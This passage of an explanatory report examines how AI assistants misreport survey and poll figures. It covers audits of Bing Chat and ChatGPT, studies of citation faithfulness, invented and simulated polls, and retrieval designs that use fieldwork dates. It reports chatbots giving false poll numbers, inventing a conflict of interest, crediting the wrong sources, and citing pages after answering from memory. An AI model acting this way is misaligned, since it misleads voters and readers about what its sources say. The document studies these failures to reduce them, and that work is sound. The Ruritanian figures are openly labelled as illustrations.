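| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 15.0% | 20.2% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

The new method changes how the model chooses each next piece of text. Before it starts writing, the model estimates for each document the probability *q* that the document contains enough information to answer the question. At every step it also calculates *c*, which is high when the document points clearly to one continuation. The sum *s* = *q* + *c* ranks the documents, and the method adjusts the model's scores *z* for the possible continuations:

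*z* = *z*(all documents) + (*s*(best) − *s*(worst)) × (*z*(best) − *z*(worst))

The best-ranked document thus gains influence and the worst-ranked one loses it. The formula does not compare the documents' dates, and an old document that answers the question clearly can rank as high as the current one. This may be partly why the method gained only one to five points and left more than three quarters of the answers wrong.

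These scores are a poor guide to commercial assistants. All three models are small, and *MINED* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, found that closed models and larger open ones were better at resisting text from the wrong period. Li and colleagues also report only whether each answer was right, so the results don't show how many errors came from outdated documents and how many from false ones.

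The grading was also strict. One question asked how an employee had responded to a simulated cyberattack in March 2025. With ordinary generation, the smallest model's answer began with a note that the documents disagreed about the date, and the grader marked it wrong for not committing to an answer. Someone who asks about a survey might prefer that reply. If one page dates the 58% to 2017 and another to 2024, reporting the disagreement gives the reader a reason to look up the fieldwork dates, while picking a year has, at best, an even chance of hiding the problem.

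## Figures credited to the wrong source, and surveys that do not exist

An AI answer can give the right percentage and year but credit the wrong source. Readers who want the rest of the survey record then look in the wrong place. For example, the question wording behind Ruritania's 58% is in the Hentzau Foundation's report. Someone who believes the *Strelsau Herald* ran the poll will search the newspaper's website and won't find it.

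The source can be wrong in four ways.

| What is wrong | Made-up example | What a reader finds on checking |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | "A *Strelsau Herald* poll found that 58% think divorce is wrong" | A real survey, by Strelsau Opinion |
| The page | The 58%, with a link to a foundation page about weddings | A real page without the figure |
| The existence of the source | "The 2025 Ruritanian Family Values Survey", with a link | An error page, and no survey of that name |
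| The respondents | A "poll" of 5,000 Ruritanians whose answers came from a language model | A real page with the figure, but no interviews |

An answer may name the *Herald* if it makes clear that the paper only reported the result. An answer that names only the foundation is incomplete, because the foundation paid for the survey but didn't do the interviews.

### Bing Chat and the polls of 2023

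*Generative AI and elections* (2023), a large audit of Microsoft's Bing Chat by the European non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, included direct questions about polls. The tests took place before the October 2023 elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland. Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with Bing's search engine.

The researchers wrote 3,515 prompts for Bing Chat, but Microsoft's defences against automated access limited them to 867. They ran some of these every day from late August to early October and collected 5,759 conversations, each with one question and its answer. Thirteen coders then classified 1,374 of the answers. They judged that 31% contained factual errors, 39% were evasive and 30% were fully accurate. Errors were more common in German (37%) than in French (24%) or English (20%).

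The researchers asked Bing Chat for the latest Bavarian polls 12 times, and it got them right three times. AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co* describes an especially large error on 12 September, when Bing Chat put the Freie Wähler (Free Voters), a party in the state government, at 4%. That day's forecasts had it between 12% and 17%. A party needs 5% to enter the Bavarian parliament, so a supporter who believed the answer might have voted for another party to avoid wasting a vote.

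Another answer, from 8 September, shows how convincing such numbers can look. Bing Chat gave what it described as the averages of the last three polls, with the Freie Wähler at 6.7%, and added that the party had lost support over a scandal involving its leader, when it had actually risen in the polls. The shares add up to 100.1%, which is normal rounding, and they all end in .0, .3 or .7, as the average of three whole-number polls would. But the answer names no pollsters and gives no fieldwork dates, so a reader couldn't tell whether Bing Chat had averaged the wrong polls, mixed up the parties or made up the numbers.

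Bing Chat's errors could damage the reputation of the sources it named. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics found that it attributed false numbers to news outlets and polling institutes that had published the correct ones. Even when it relied on a single source, its numbers often differed from those on the linked page, and it sometimes ranked the parties in a different order.

The table covers questions about the latest polls in the three elections and shows five of the sites that Bing Chat cited.

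| Cited site | Answers that cited it | Share with a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 40 | 42% |
| Politico | 32 | 34% |
| PolitPro | 31 | 39% |
| DAWUM | 26 | 81% |
| Frankfurter Rundschau | 13 | 85% |

These rates don't measure the accuracy of the sites, because an answer with one error and five links counts against all five. DAWUM collects polls from many institutes, so it has several numbers for each party, and a model could easily copy one from the wrong row. But PolitPro also collects polls, and its rate was less than half of DAWUM's. The mix of questions and languages may explain some of the difference.

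The researchers misread one such percentage themselves. According to their appendix, 39% of Bing Chat's citations of SRF, the Swiss public broadcaster, were in answers with errors (74 of 190). But in the main text they write that SRF appeared in 39% of the incorrect answers. There were 420 incorrect answers, so the true share is at most 18%. The same mistake is easy to make with surveys. For example, if 39% of the people who oppose divorce are over 60, it doesn't follow that 39% of people over 60 oppose divorce.

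Before the elections, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft several of the prompts, including one about Bavarian polls, and Microsoft replied that it had corrected some of the answers. In a small retest after the Bavarian election, when there were no new polls to track, Bing Chat gave the Bavarian poll numbers correctly both times. It still invented answers to other questions. When the researchers asked about corruption allegations against a Swiss politician, Bing Chat made up a conflict of interest and cited AlgorithmWatch's own website, which had published criticism of Bing Chat.

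Later tests suggest that chatbots have become better at reporting polls. In August 2024, AlgorithmWatch and CASM Technology collected 107,021 answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot about three German state elections. Marsh (2024), in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, reports some improvement since the year before but still considers the chatbots unreliable. The graders marked an answer as incomplete if the chatbot acknowledged that its poll results were out of date but gave no newer ones.

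Jana Peters's study of ChatGPT before the German federal election of February 2025 comes closest to repeating the Bavarian questions. Bruns (2026) summarises Peters's conference talk in *Does ChatGPT Accurately Report Pre-Election Opinion Polling Patterns?*. Every day from 29 January to 23 February, the project asked ChatGPT on two devices for each major party's share according to several polling institutes, and for an average. Asking about separate institutes tests attribution as well as accuracy, because a number that is right for one institute can be wrong for another.

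ChatGPT's numbers were broadly accurate, but on some days they differed markedly from the real polls for the Christian Democrats, the Left Party and the AfD. The two devices also gave somewhat inconsistent results. Polls before a national election are among the easiest to find, because institutes publish new ones every few days and many sites list them, which is not the case for surveys about divorce.

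### Tracing a quotation to its publisher

*How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), a Tow Center study, tested attribution with quotations rather than polls. The Tow Center asked ChatGPT to identify the sources of 200 quotations from 20 news publishers, using only quotations for which Google or Bing returned the original article in the top three results. ChatGPT's answers were partly or entirely wrong in 153 cases, and only seven of those answers expressed any doubt. One wrong answer credited *Time* magazine with a letter that had appeared in the *Orlando Sentinel*.

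In February 2025 the Tow Center ran a larger version with eight AI search tools, described in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. It gave each tool 200 excerpts, for 1,600 queries in all, and the tools answered more than 60% of them incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, and even when it identified the right article, it often linked to an address that didn't exist.

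Neither test shows how often the tools get publication dates wrong. In 2024 an answer needed the right publisher, date and web address to count as fully correct, but the Tow Center gave no separate error rate for dates. In 2025 it asked for the date again but graded only the article, the publisher and the address. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about a *Washington Post* article from 8 October 2024 in the first test, it credited *The New York Times* and gave the wrong date, but it got everything right when they repeated the question.

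OpenAI called the 2024 study "an atypical test" and objected that the Tow Center had withheld its data. Few people do ask a chatbot to trace a quotation, and 40 of the study's 200 quotations came from publishers that had blocked ChatGPT's search crawler. The Tow Center argues that a tool without access to a publisher's site should decline to answer or express doubt rather than guess.

A survey figure is harder to trace than a long quotation in one respect. A long quotation usually has one original, and any other page with the same words is a copy. The number 58% appears on many pages about unrelated subjects, and even the right 58% may be on a dozen pages that differ in how much of the survey record they preserve. But an article about a survey often names the pollster, so an assistant that reads it carefully has a clue that a bare quotation lacks.

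ChatGPT has also credited quotations to sites that had copied the original articles. In one case it cited a website that had plagiarised an entire *New York Times* article, and in another it credited an *MIT Technology Review* piece to a site that had republished it. Both pages contained the quoted words, so the citations would have passed a check of whether the cited page supports the claim. An assistant makes the same error when it finds the 58% on a blog and credits the blog.

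The tools have changed since these tests. The EBU's audit later in 2025 still found frequent sourcing problems, though it used different questions and standards. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a Nieman Lab analysis in which ChatGPT was still the worst of four chatbots at crediting the news outlets it used.

Factual accuracy may have improved faster than attribution. CyberScoop reports that when a non-profit tested AI answers to voters' questions in US swing states in 2025, 6.9% of Google AI's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's had factual errors. In follow-up tests in three of the states in 2026, the error rate was zero for both. The questions covered matters with official answers, such as candidates and polling places.

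### When a page supports the figure but the model didn't use it

Suppose a model learned the 58% figure in training, and a search then returns the 2024 country comparison, which has the same number. The answer cites that page, and anyone who checks will find the figure there, but the model may have written it from memory and added the link afterwards.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They distinguish a correct citation, which has citation support, from a faithful one, which also reflects how the model arrived at its answer. A citation of document *a* for statement *s* is faithful if

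- *a* is among the documents that the search retrieved,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

In one example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this. If the model took the answer from the document, the citation is faithful. If the answer came from the model's training and the model then searched for a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The answer and citation look the same in both cases. A model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife only because it contains the word "Berlin", which would make the citation incorrect.

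Wallat and colleagues tested for this behaviour in Command R+, a model designed for retrieval-augmented answers. They gave it questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase that the model had cited one passage for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage that didn't support the claim, and asked the question again. If the model cited the altered passage for that phrase, it was probably matching words rather than citing the passage its answer came from.

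The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and in 12% when it was a random passage. These rates cover only the roughly two thirds of repeat answers that contained the same phrase again.

The newest measurement adds a control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that a model might cite a passage without any planted words, so they subtract that rate:

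attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The control matters most when the altered passage already had a citation elsewhere in the answer. The researchers had selected passages that Qwen2.5-7B already cited, so without planted words it cited them in every case. With planted words, it cited them somewhere in the new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, a high rate that resulted from the selection.

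For their main result, Khan and Bhuyan inserted four consecutive words from the model's sentence into a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence.

| Question set | Origin of the passages | Claims tested | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 2.9% |

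The drop from 57% to these rates doesn't show that models have improved. The two studies used different models and phrases, and Khan and Bhuyan counted all the repeat answers. They also tested three versions of the same model that other researchers had trained to search the web by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully overall, and one did slightly worse. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. All four models are small, and the rates for commercial assistants may differ.

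When planting text moves a citation, it shows that the model can choose sources by matching words, but the original citation may still have been faithful. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer. Checking that assumption would require examining the model's internal computations, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) does. That paper describes the causal influence of cited documents as a critical assumption that nobody has verified.

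Choosing citations by matching words is particularly risky with surveys because percentages are short and often recur. A page reporting that 58% of Ruritanian adults own a bicycle shares the words "58% of Ruritanian adults" with a claim about divorce. A model that matches words could cite the bicycle page for the divorce claim, and the reader would find the same number reported for a different question.

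For a reader who only wants to verify a figure, whether the cited page supports it matters more than whether the model used the page. If the page gives the 58%, the pollster and the fieldwork dates, the reader can check the claim either way. The model's use of the page matters when the evidence changes. If the website replaces the 58% with the 41% from 2025, a model that relies on the page should update its answer, but one that writes from memory may keep giving 58% and linking to a page that no longer contains it.

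### Surveys that nobody carried out

A broken link is weak evidence that a survey never existed. Pollsters reorganise their websites, and an assistant can invent a web address for a real report, as Grok 3 did for real articles. An invented survey can also come with a working link to a pollster's home page. A reader has to look for the survey itself, searching by its question, population and reported figure as well as its title.

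For instance, a search for the title "Ruritanian Family Values Survey" finds nothing, but a search for the question and the percentage leads to the foundation's 2017 report. The 58% is real even though the survey's name and year are false, so a reader who stopped after failing to find the title would wrongly conclude that the figure was made up.

A similar distinction came up in a 2025 court case. Music publishers suing Anthropic accused one of its expert witnesses of citing an academic article that didn't exist. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had found a real article and asked Claude to format the citation. The lawyer called the result "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority". The judge also sharply distinguished a citation error from an AI hallucination, though she considered the matter very serious.

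Raw Story's *Misinformation expert cites bogus studies* describes a November 2024 court filing in which opposing lawyers said that a misinformation expert's sworn declaration cited a study that didn't exist. They argued that a language model had probably generated the citation.

Neither case involved a poll. Chatbots in the Just Facts tests often cited web pages that didn't exist, so they could clearly invent a survey too. But none of the audits includes a confirmed case in which an assistant credited a real polling organisation with a survey it never ran. The Bavarian answer about "the last three polls" comes close, but it didn't name a pollster who could have denied running them.

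Citations of nonexistent surveys may be rare, or they may just be hard to prove. Proving that a survey doesn't exist requires a complete list of the pollster's work, including unpublished surveys for private clients, so often only the pollster can settle the question. If a reader can find no public trace of the survey, that is reason enough not to rely on the figure.

### Fabricated polls on real websites

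In 2026 two self-described polling firms in the United States admitted to publishing made-up results. People carried out both hoaxes, and the published accounts don't mention AI assistants repeating the numbers. But an assistant that quoted one of these polls accurately and linked to the right page would still be spreading a false figure.

The firm Median Strategies appeared in August 2026. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the firm posted at least three "polls", including one that put the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, about 12 points ahead. Bass's campaign shared the result and a newspaper covered it. Within days the firm admitted that it had invented the numbers as a "social experiment". AAPOR (2026), the main association of US pollsters, said in its statement, "No individuals responded to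 survey questions."

*The New York Times* and the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne had left the Median polls out of their databases before anyone knew the polls were fake. They did so because the firm hadn't disclosed basic facts, such as who ran it, and didn't reply when they asked.

The second hoax got past that check. Business Standard's *Fake poll on US midterm elections spooks media houses, politicians* reports that Wedgewood Polling answered the *Times*'s detailed questions about its identity, methods and funding, and that the newspaper then added 15 of the firm's polls to its tracker. FiftyPlusOne doubted Wedgewood's numbers for Mississippi, and its own survey on the platform that Wedgewood claimed to use confirmed those doubts. According to Gulf News' *‘Fake’ pollsters hit US midterms*, Wedgewood then admitted in October that it had made up "most" of its data.

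By then the polls had done harm. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said that donations dried up after a Wedgewood poll put her support in single digits. The *Times* has removed all 15 polls from its tracker, but that doesn't remove them from articles and social media posts. An assistant that finds an old post could still present the numbers as real, and a model that learned them in training has no record of the retraction unless its training data included that too.

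AAPOR warns that sophisticated AI tools make phony pollsters harder to identify. A survey record that looks complete is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, especially when the firm is unknown. FiftyPlusOne's repeat survey was a stronger test than any questionnaire about methods, but few readers could afford to run a survey themselves.

### Simulated respondents reported as polls

A researcher might simulate survey respondents by telling a language model that it is a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio, asking it a survey question, and repeating this with thousands of other descriptions. Adding up the answers gives percentages that look like poll results.

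In a Pew Research Center *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, says that Pew interviews only real people and has used AI respondents only in experiments. She says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree. She accepts that these estimates may become more accurate, but her main objection, that the purpose of polling is to let people speak for themselves, would remain.

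Kennedy distinguishes simulated respondents from bogus ones, who click through real surveys without answering honestly to collect the reward. Bogus respondents spoil some of the data when a pollster tries to interview people, whereas a researcher running a simulation never intends to interview anyone. Some fraudsters now use AI to complete surveys on a large scale. Bogus respondents mostly threaten surveys that anyone can join, but Pew invites a random selection of US addresses by post.

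Supporters of using AI to simulate poll responses point to a real problem with ordinary polls. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, note that the response rate for US telephone surveys fell from over 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018, which makes polls expensive and raises doubts about who still answers. *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* used ChatGPT to simulate thousands of responses for less than a thousandth of the cost of a human survey. It proposed such systems as a supplement to polls and focus groups, and openly compared its results with a large survey of real Americans.

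The simulation worked well for some questions on which the parties strongly disagree, but it often missed differences by age, race and gender. It also exaggerated the partisan divide over the war in Ukraine, which began after the model's training data ended. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* used ChatGPT's answers to estimate how personal characteristics relate to people's feelings towards various groups, and 48% of those estimates differed significantly from estimates based on a real survey. A simulation can therefore get an overall percentage roughly right but be wrong about which groups hold the opinion.

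Familiar survey questions are the easiest to simulate. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* reports an error of around four points for Donald Trump's approval rating and much poorer results for less common questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from such findings, but the pattern is plausible because a model's training data includes thousands of reports about presidential approval. The main difficulty with the method is that researchers can verify a simulation only where a human survey already exists, while a simulation would be most useful where there is none.

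Parikh and colleagues compared daily predictions that nine model configurations made during the 2024 US campaign with five real polls. All nine overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably. The median prediction was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two GPT models went above 80%. Models with web search did not consistently do better. The prompts asked the models to predict exit polls rather than report an existing survey, so the results don't measure citation errors. The models are also now old, but the results show that a model can produce a precise percentage for public opinion that no poll supports.

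A large simulated sample can also look more reliable than it is. For 100,000 simulated respondents and a share near 50%, the usual formula gives

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100,000) = 0.0031, or 0.3 points

This describes only the random variation between runs of the simulation. If the model is four points off, generating more answers just gives a more exact estimate of the wrong number. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* cites work by the psychologist Jamie Cummins, who found that a few of the researcher's setup decisions can greatly change how well a simulation matches human data.

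The same article quotes a more moderate proposal, in which researchers use AI to improve a study's design but keep human samples as the standard for the data. For example, a pollster could test a questionnaire on simulated respondents before paying for interviews. That use is easy to defend because any published percentage would still come from people. Publishing a simulated percentage can also be honest if it is labeled as simulated, although AAPOR's code would not allow it to be called a "poll".

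Reports that repeat a simulated figure may drop the label saying it was simulated. Newspapers already omit the fieldwork dates and question wording of real surveys, and they could just as easily shorten "a simulation of 5,000 Ruritanians" to "5,000 Ruritanians". An assistant that finds the shortened version has no way to detect that nobody was interviewed. Futurism reports that Aaru and similar companies have raised hundreds of millions of dollars and formed partnerships with organisations including Gallup. If a polling company publishes both interviews and simulations, readers can't tell from its name alone which kind of figure an AI answer is quoting.

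## Checks on the data and the search

Pollsters, website owners and developers can prevent some of these errors before the model starts writing. The pollster has to publish the fieldwork dates, a web page or archive has to store them where software can read them, and the search has to use them when choosing results. Researchers have mostly tested such measures on software manuals, company reports and policy documents, so one can only infer how well they would work for surveys.

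### What pollsters must disclose

Professional rules require fieldwork dates. AAPOR requires researchers to give the dates when they release results, and to make a reasonable effort to put them where readers can find them without following several links. If a result combines several samples, researchers must give the dates for each one. ESOMAR and WAPOR have a similar rule for researchers worldwide. The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* lists what every published report of a member company's poll must include.

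| Rules | Fieldwork dates | Question wording | Deadline for further details |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPOR | At release | At release | 30 days after a request |
| ESOMAR and WAPOR | In the survey report, online or elsewhere in print | Exact wording, unless the question is already familiar or an earlier report gave it | 24 hours after publication |
| British Polling Council | In every published report | In the report where practical, and in the full tables | Two working days, or on request |

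The British rules also apply when a client publishes a number from a private poll. The pollster must then disclose the dates, the question wording and any unpublished findings that cast doubt on the number. A reader, or an assistant that can open the pollster's website, can use these disclosures to trace a percentage that a politician has quoted without details.

AAPOR's code could also help with simulated respondents. It requires researchers to report how many human responses they obtained from each source of respondents, so an honest report of a simulated "poll" would show zero. If researchers mix in AI-generated answers, they must make clear that not all participants were human.

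These rules bind only the organisations' members, and they mostly govern what pollsters publish, not what later pages repeat. The British Polling Council's members promise only to "endeavour" to have newspapers and broadcasters include the required items. Compliance is also a problem, since at most 37% of the Dutch pollsters' own reports gave the fieldwork dates.

Where a pollster puts a margin of error may matter as much as whether it is there. Louwerse and van Dijk estimated that a Dutch news report had a 6% probability of mentioning a poll's margin of error when the pollster gave none, and 7% when the pollster gave a traditional one, often in small print near the end. The probability was 74% when the headline figure was itself a range, such as "15–19 seats".

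Pollsters might get fieldwork dates into the news in the same way, by giving the headline figure as "58% in spring 2017" instead of "58%". The study didn't test this, and its example of a source that published ranges, the Peilingwijzer, is a polling average that journalists may have treated differently for other reasons. But the change would take little effort, and it would keep the date in the same sentence as the number when a search system splits the page into passages.

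### Storing the date for software

Survey archives keep questionnaires and data files for later researchers, and many describe their holdings in a format called DDI (Data Documentation Initiative). A notice on the DDI Alliance's page *CESSDA Data Catalogue updated* (2019) announces that DDI became an international standard in 2026. The CESSDA catalogue combines descriptions of survey data from archives across Europe.

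DDI has separate fields for two dates that are easy to confuse. The DDI Alliance's *element &lt;collDate&gt; (global)* defines the field for the dates of data collection, and its *element &lt;timePrd&gt; (global)* defines the field for the period the data refer to, expressly excluding the collection dates. If interviewers asked Ruritanians in March 2017 how many weddings they had attended in 2016, the first field would contain March 2017 and the second 2016.

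For the made-up divorce survey, the collection dates would look like this:

```
<collDate event="start" date="2017-03-03">3 March 2017</collDate>
<collDate event="end" date="2017-04-09">9 April 2017</collDate>
```

Software that reads these lines doesn't have to infer what the dates mean. But the DDI Alliance only recommends the two fields, so an archive can leave them out.

The distinction can also disappear when an archive converts its records. Both fields correspond to a single element, "Coverage", in Dublin Core, a simpler vocabulary that libraries and websites use to describe many kinds of material. For the wedding survey, "Coverage" could mean either year. An opinion question usually has the same date in both fields, so the loss is less serious. It could still matter for a survey wave that lasted from 2017 to 2022, if the record gave the whole wave in one field and the Ruritanian interviews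 in the other.

Ordinary websites can label their contents with schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines read. Its temporalCoverage label gives the period that the content describes, and datePublished gives the date of publication. A 2024 page with the 58% figure should have 2017 as its temporalCoverage and 2024 as its datePublished. If a search system reads only datePublished, it will misdate the survey even though the page is labelled correctly.

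*Google Dataset Search by the Numbers* (Benjelloun, Chen and Noy, 2020) reports how often websites filled in such labels, based on the descriptions of 28 million datasets that Google's dataset search engine had collected by March 2020.

| Information | Share of datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| Organisation that provided the data | 85% |
| Period covered | 45% |
| Date modified | 37% |
| Date published | 31% |
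| Date created | 10% |

Ten websites, including several large collections of economic statistics, supplied 65% of these datasets, so the 45% depends heavily on what a few site owners chose to do. The datasets were also of every kind, and the share for surveys could be quite different. The count leaves out news articles and blog posts that repeat a survey figure. Such pages seldom have a reason to label the period the figure covers, so the share for all pages with survey figures is probably much lower.

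Even correct labels can produce the wrong date. Benjelloun and colleagues found that publishers used "created", "published" and "modified" inconsistently, so the search engine took the most recent of the three. If a description had no date, the search engine used the date the web page last changed, as it did for 10.7 million of the 24.7 million datasets with a known date (43%). This is a sensible way to find out when a dataset was last updated, but not when a survey took place.

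Attribution is loose in the same way. The search engine merges the labels for publisher and creator because data owners do not really distinguish between them. In the Ruritanian example, Strelsau Opinion, which did the interviews, and the *Strelsau Herald*, which printed the result, could end up in the same field.

### A ranking that uses the right date

Once a system has a date, it can rank newer material higher. Suppose someone asks in December 2026 how many Ruritanians want to keep the monarchy, and the search scores each page as follows:

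score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × recency

Recency starts at 1 and halves every two years:

recency = 2^(−age in years / 2)

The two candidates are an autumn 2026 article that repeats a figure from a 2012 survey and a 2024 report on a 2023 survey. The article's wording is slightly closer to the question. Its score is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.93 = 0.91 when calculated using the age of the page.

| Page | Similarity | Age of page | Score by page age | Age of fieldwork | Score by fieldwork age |
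|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 article with the 2012 figure | 0.90 | 0.2 years | 0.91 | 14 years | 0.63 |
| 2024 report with the 2023 figure | 0.85 | 2 years | 0.75 | 3 years | 0.70 |

When recency is measured by page age, the article with the 14-year-old figure ranks first. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the article also scores higher on similarity, and giving recency more weight would widen its lead. With fieldwork dates, the report on the newer survey ranks first as long as recency has a weight of at least 13%. Recency therefore helps only if the system has stored the right date, as the test with wrongly dated medical and legal documents also showed.

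How quickly a text's recency score falls also matters. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes a score with four parts, one of which halves every 30 days by default and drops to a small minimum once the text's validity period ends. In a test on 138 questions about artificial policy documents, the full method ranked the right text first 62% of the time, compared with 31% for similarity alone, and cut stale answers from 35% to 13%.

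A 30-day half-life would be far too short for most surveys. After a year, recency would be about 0.0002, so a survey from 2023 and one from 2012 would both count as completely out of date. Similarity would then decide the ranking, and the article with the 2012 figure would win again, by 0.63 to 0.60, even though the system had the correct fieldwork dates. In this example, the 2012 figure wins with any half-life shorter than about a year. The paper describes its settings as defaults that developers should adjust. For surveys, the half-life should depend on how fast opinion changes on the question.

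Developers also have to decide how to handle pages that give no fieldwork dates. Using the page date brings back the original error. Setting recency to zero avoids it but penalises new surveys when articles about them omit the dates. For example, an article with a similarity of 0.90 but no fieldwork dates would score 0.63 and rank below the three-year-old survey, even if it reported a poll from last month. A better solution is to follow the article's link to the pollster and look for the dates there, though this requires another page visit.

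The date must also reach the model, even when the search returns only the passage with the percentage. The system in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings* labels every retrieved passage with its version, age and any known conflicts before passing it to the model. A developer could similarly attach a survey's fieldwork dates, pollster and question wording to every passage from its report.

### Marking old figures as replaced

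Ranking moves an old figure down the results but doesn't remove it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* describes a stricter system called MemStrata, which keeps a ledger of facts and marks a fact as replaced when a new value arrives. The paper's author works for the company that makes MemStrata.

MemStrata breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value. In "The service runs on port 8000", the subject is the service, the relation is "runs on port" and the value is 8000. If a later statement has the same subject and relation but gives port 8080, MemStrata closes the old entry and opens a new one. The old entry stays in the ledger, but ordinary searches no longer return it. The rule doesn't depend on how similar the two sentences are, and no language model has to judge them.

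The main test used 90 made-up cases about software, such as renamed functions and changed settings. In each case the system received two sentences that were identical except for one value, then a question about the current value. When the model had to answer, ordinary retrieval gave the old value in 29 of the 90 cases (15% to 40%, depending on the type of change), while MemStrata gave it in one. When the model could decline to answer, ordinary retrieval gave the old value in 5% to 30% of cases.

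The test cases suited the method unusually well. A software setting has one current value, and the sentences all followed simple templates, so MemStrata identified the subject, relation and value correctly about 97% of the time. On a set of messier sentences it was correct only about 44% of the time, though the author set that test aside as flawed. News reports about surveys are closer to the messy sentences, since one paragraph may contain five percentages for three groups of people.

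The tests also judged which statement was newer by the order in which the statements arrived, not by their dates, although the ledger has fields for the period in which a fact is valid. If such a system first read the 41% in the report on the 2025 divorce survey and then a 2026 blog post repeating the 58% from 2017, it would mark the 41% as replaced.

Automatic replacement can go wrong with surveys even when all the dates are right. Suppose the ledger's entry for "Ruritanians who disapprove of divorce" lists 41% from 2025, and then a new result arrives. The results in the table are made up.

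| New result | What the simple rule does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 39% in 2026, same question and population | Replaces the 41% | The same |
| 18% in 2026 who want the law to forbid divorce | Replaces the 41% | Keep both, because the question is different |
| 47% in a 2026 poll of voters | Replaces the 41% | Keep both, because the population is different |
| 44% in 2026 from an online panel that anyone can join | Replaces the 41% | Keep both and report the difference in method |

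The second case is the most harmful, because an assistant would report that disapproval had fallen from 41% to 18% in a year even though the two surveys measured different opinions.

A developer could prevent this by making the ledger compare the question wording, population and method before it replaces a figure. But if the match has to be exact, changing one word in a question will create a new entry, and the old figure will stay marked as current indefinitely. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, as with the Indonesian surveys that explained sharia in one round but not in the next. A language model could suggest matches, but a person who knows the surveys should check them.

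Surveys repeated in numbered waves are like software manuals with numbered versions. *VersionRAG* describes a system for such manuals. A language model reads the title and version number from the first pages of each document, and the system links the versions in order and records the changes between them. For each question, the model identifies the relevant version, and the system searches only that version.

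The researchers tested the method on 100 questions about 34 software documents. With the strongest of three language models, it answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. With GPT-4o mini, the scores were 79% and 53%. With the small Llama 3 8B, they were 55% and 47%, a gap that could be due to chance in a test of this size. The method evidently needs a fairly capable model.

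The method did best when the question named a version. On those questions it was always right with the strongest model, while ordinary retrieval was right 55% of the time. A question like "What did wave 7 of the World Values Survey find in Ruritania?" names a version, but few people know which wave they want. The method also has nothing to link when two unrelated pollsters ask about the same subject. Because it takes a document's details from the first pages, it would miss fieldwork dates in a note at the end unless a developer changed that step.

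*RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (Han, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach that suits surveys better than replacing old figures with new ones. The system stores a time with every fact and keeps a company's revenue for 2021 and its revenue for 2022 as separate entries. Ruritania's 58% would likewise remain the figure for 2017 after the 41% for 2025 arrived, so the system could answer questions about either year and about the change between them.

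The system first identifies the period a question is about, then scores facts from any other time as zero. Han and colleagues tested it on questions about companies' earnings calls, which follow a regular schedule, and report that it clearly outperformed existing systems. Surveys are less regular. If someone asks about opinion in 2026 and the last survey was in 2025, a strict filter would discard the best available figure, so the rule for surveys would have to be "the latest result up to this date". The system also relies on a language model to find the time in the text, so it could still get the wrong year from a page without fieldwork dates.

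A simpler measure, which needs no ledger, is to label old figures as outdated. Before the main MemStrata tests, an earlier version labelled old facts "outdated", and removing the label reduced the accuracy of a system with ordinary retrieval and a re-ranker by 14 points. A pollster could add a line at the top of an old report giving the date it repeated the question and linking to the new result. The warning wouldn't always work, since some models repeat old information even after identifying it as outdated, but it would also help human readers.

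### Querying a database instead of the web

An assistant could also request the figure directly from a database. Google's Data Commons combines public statistics from many sources, and Google provides tools that let language models query it. A survey archive could do the same for opinion data. A query about divorce would return a row with the 41%, the question wording, the population, the pollster and the fieldwork dates, with no page date to mistake for the date of the survey.

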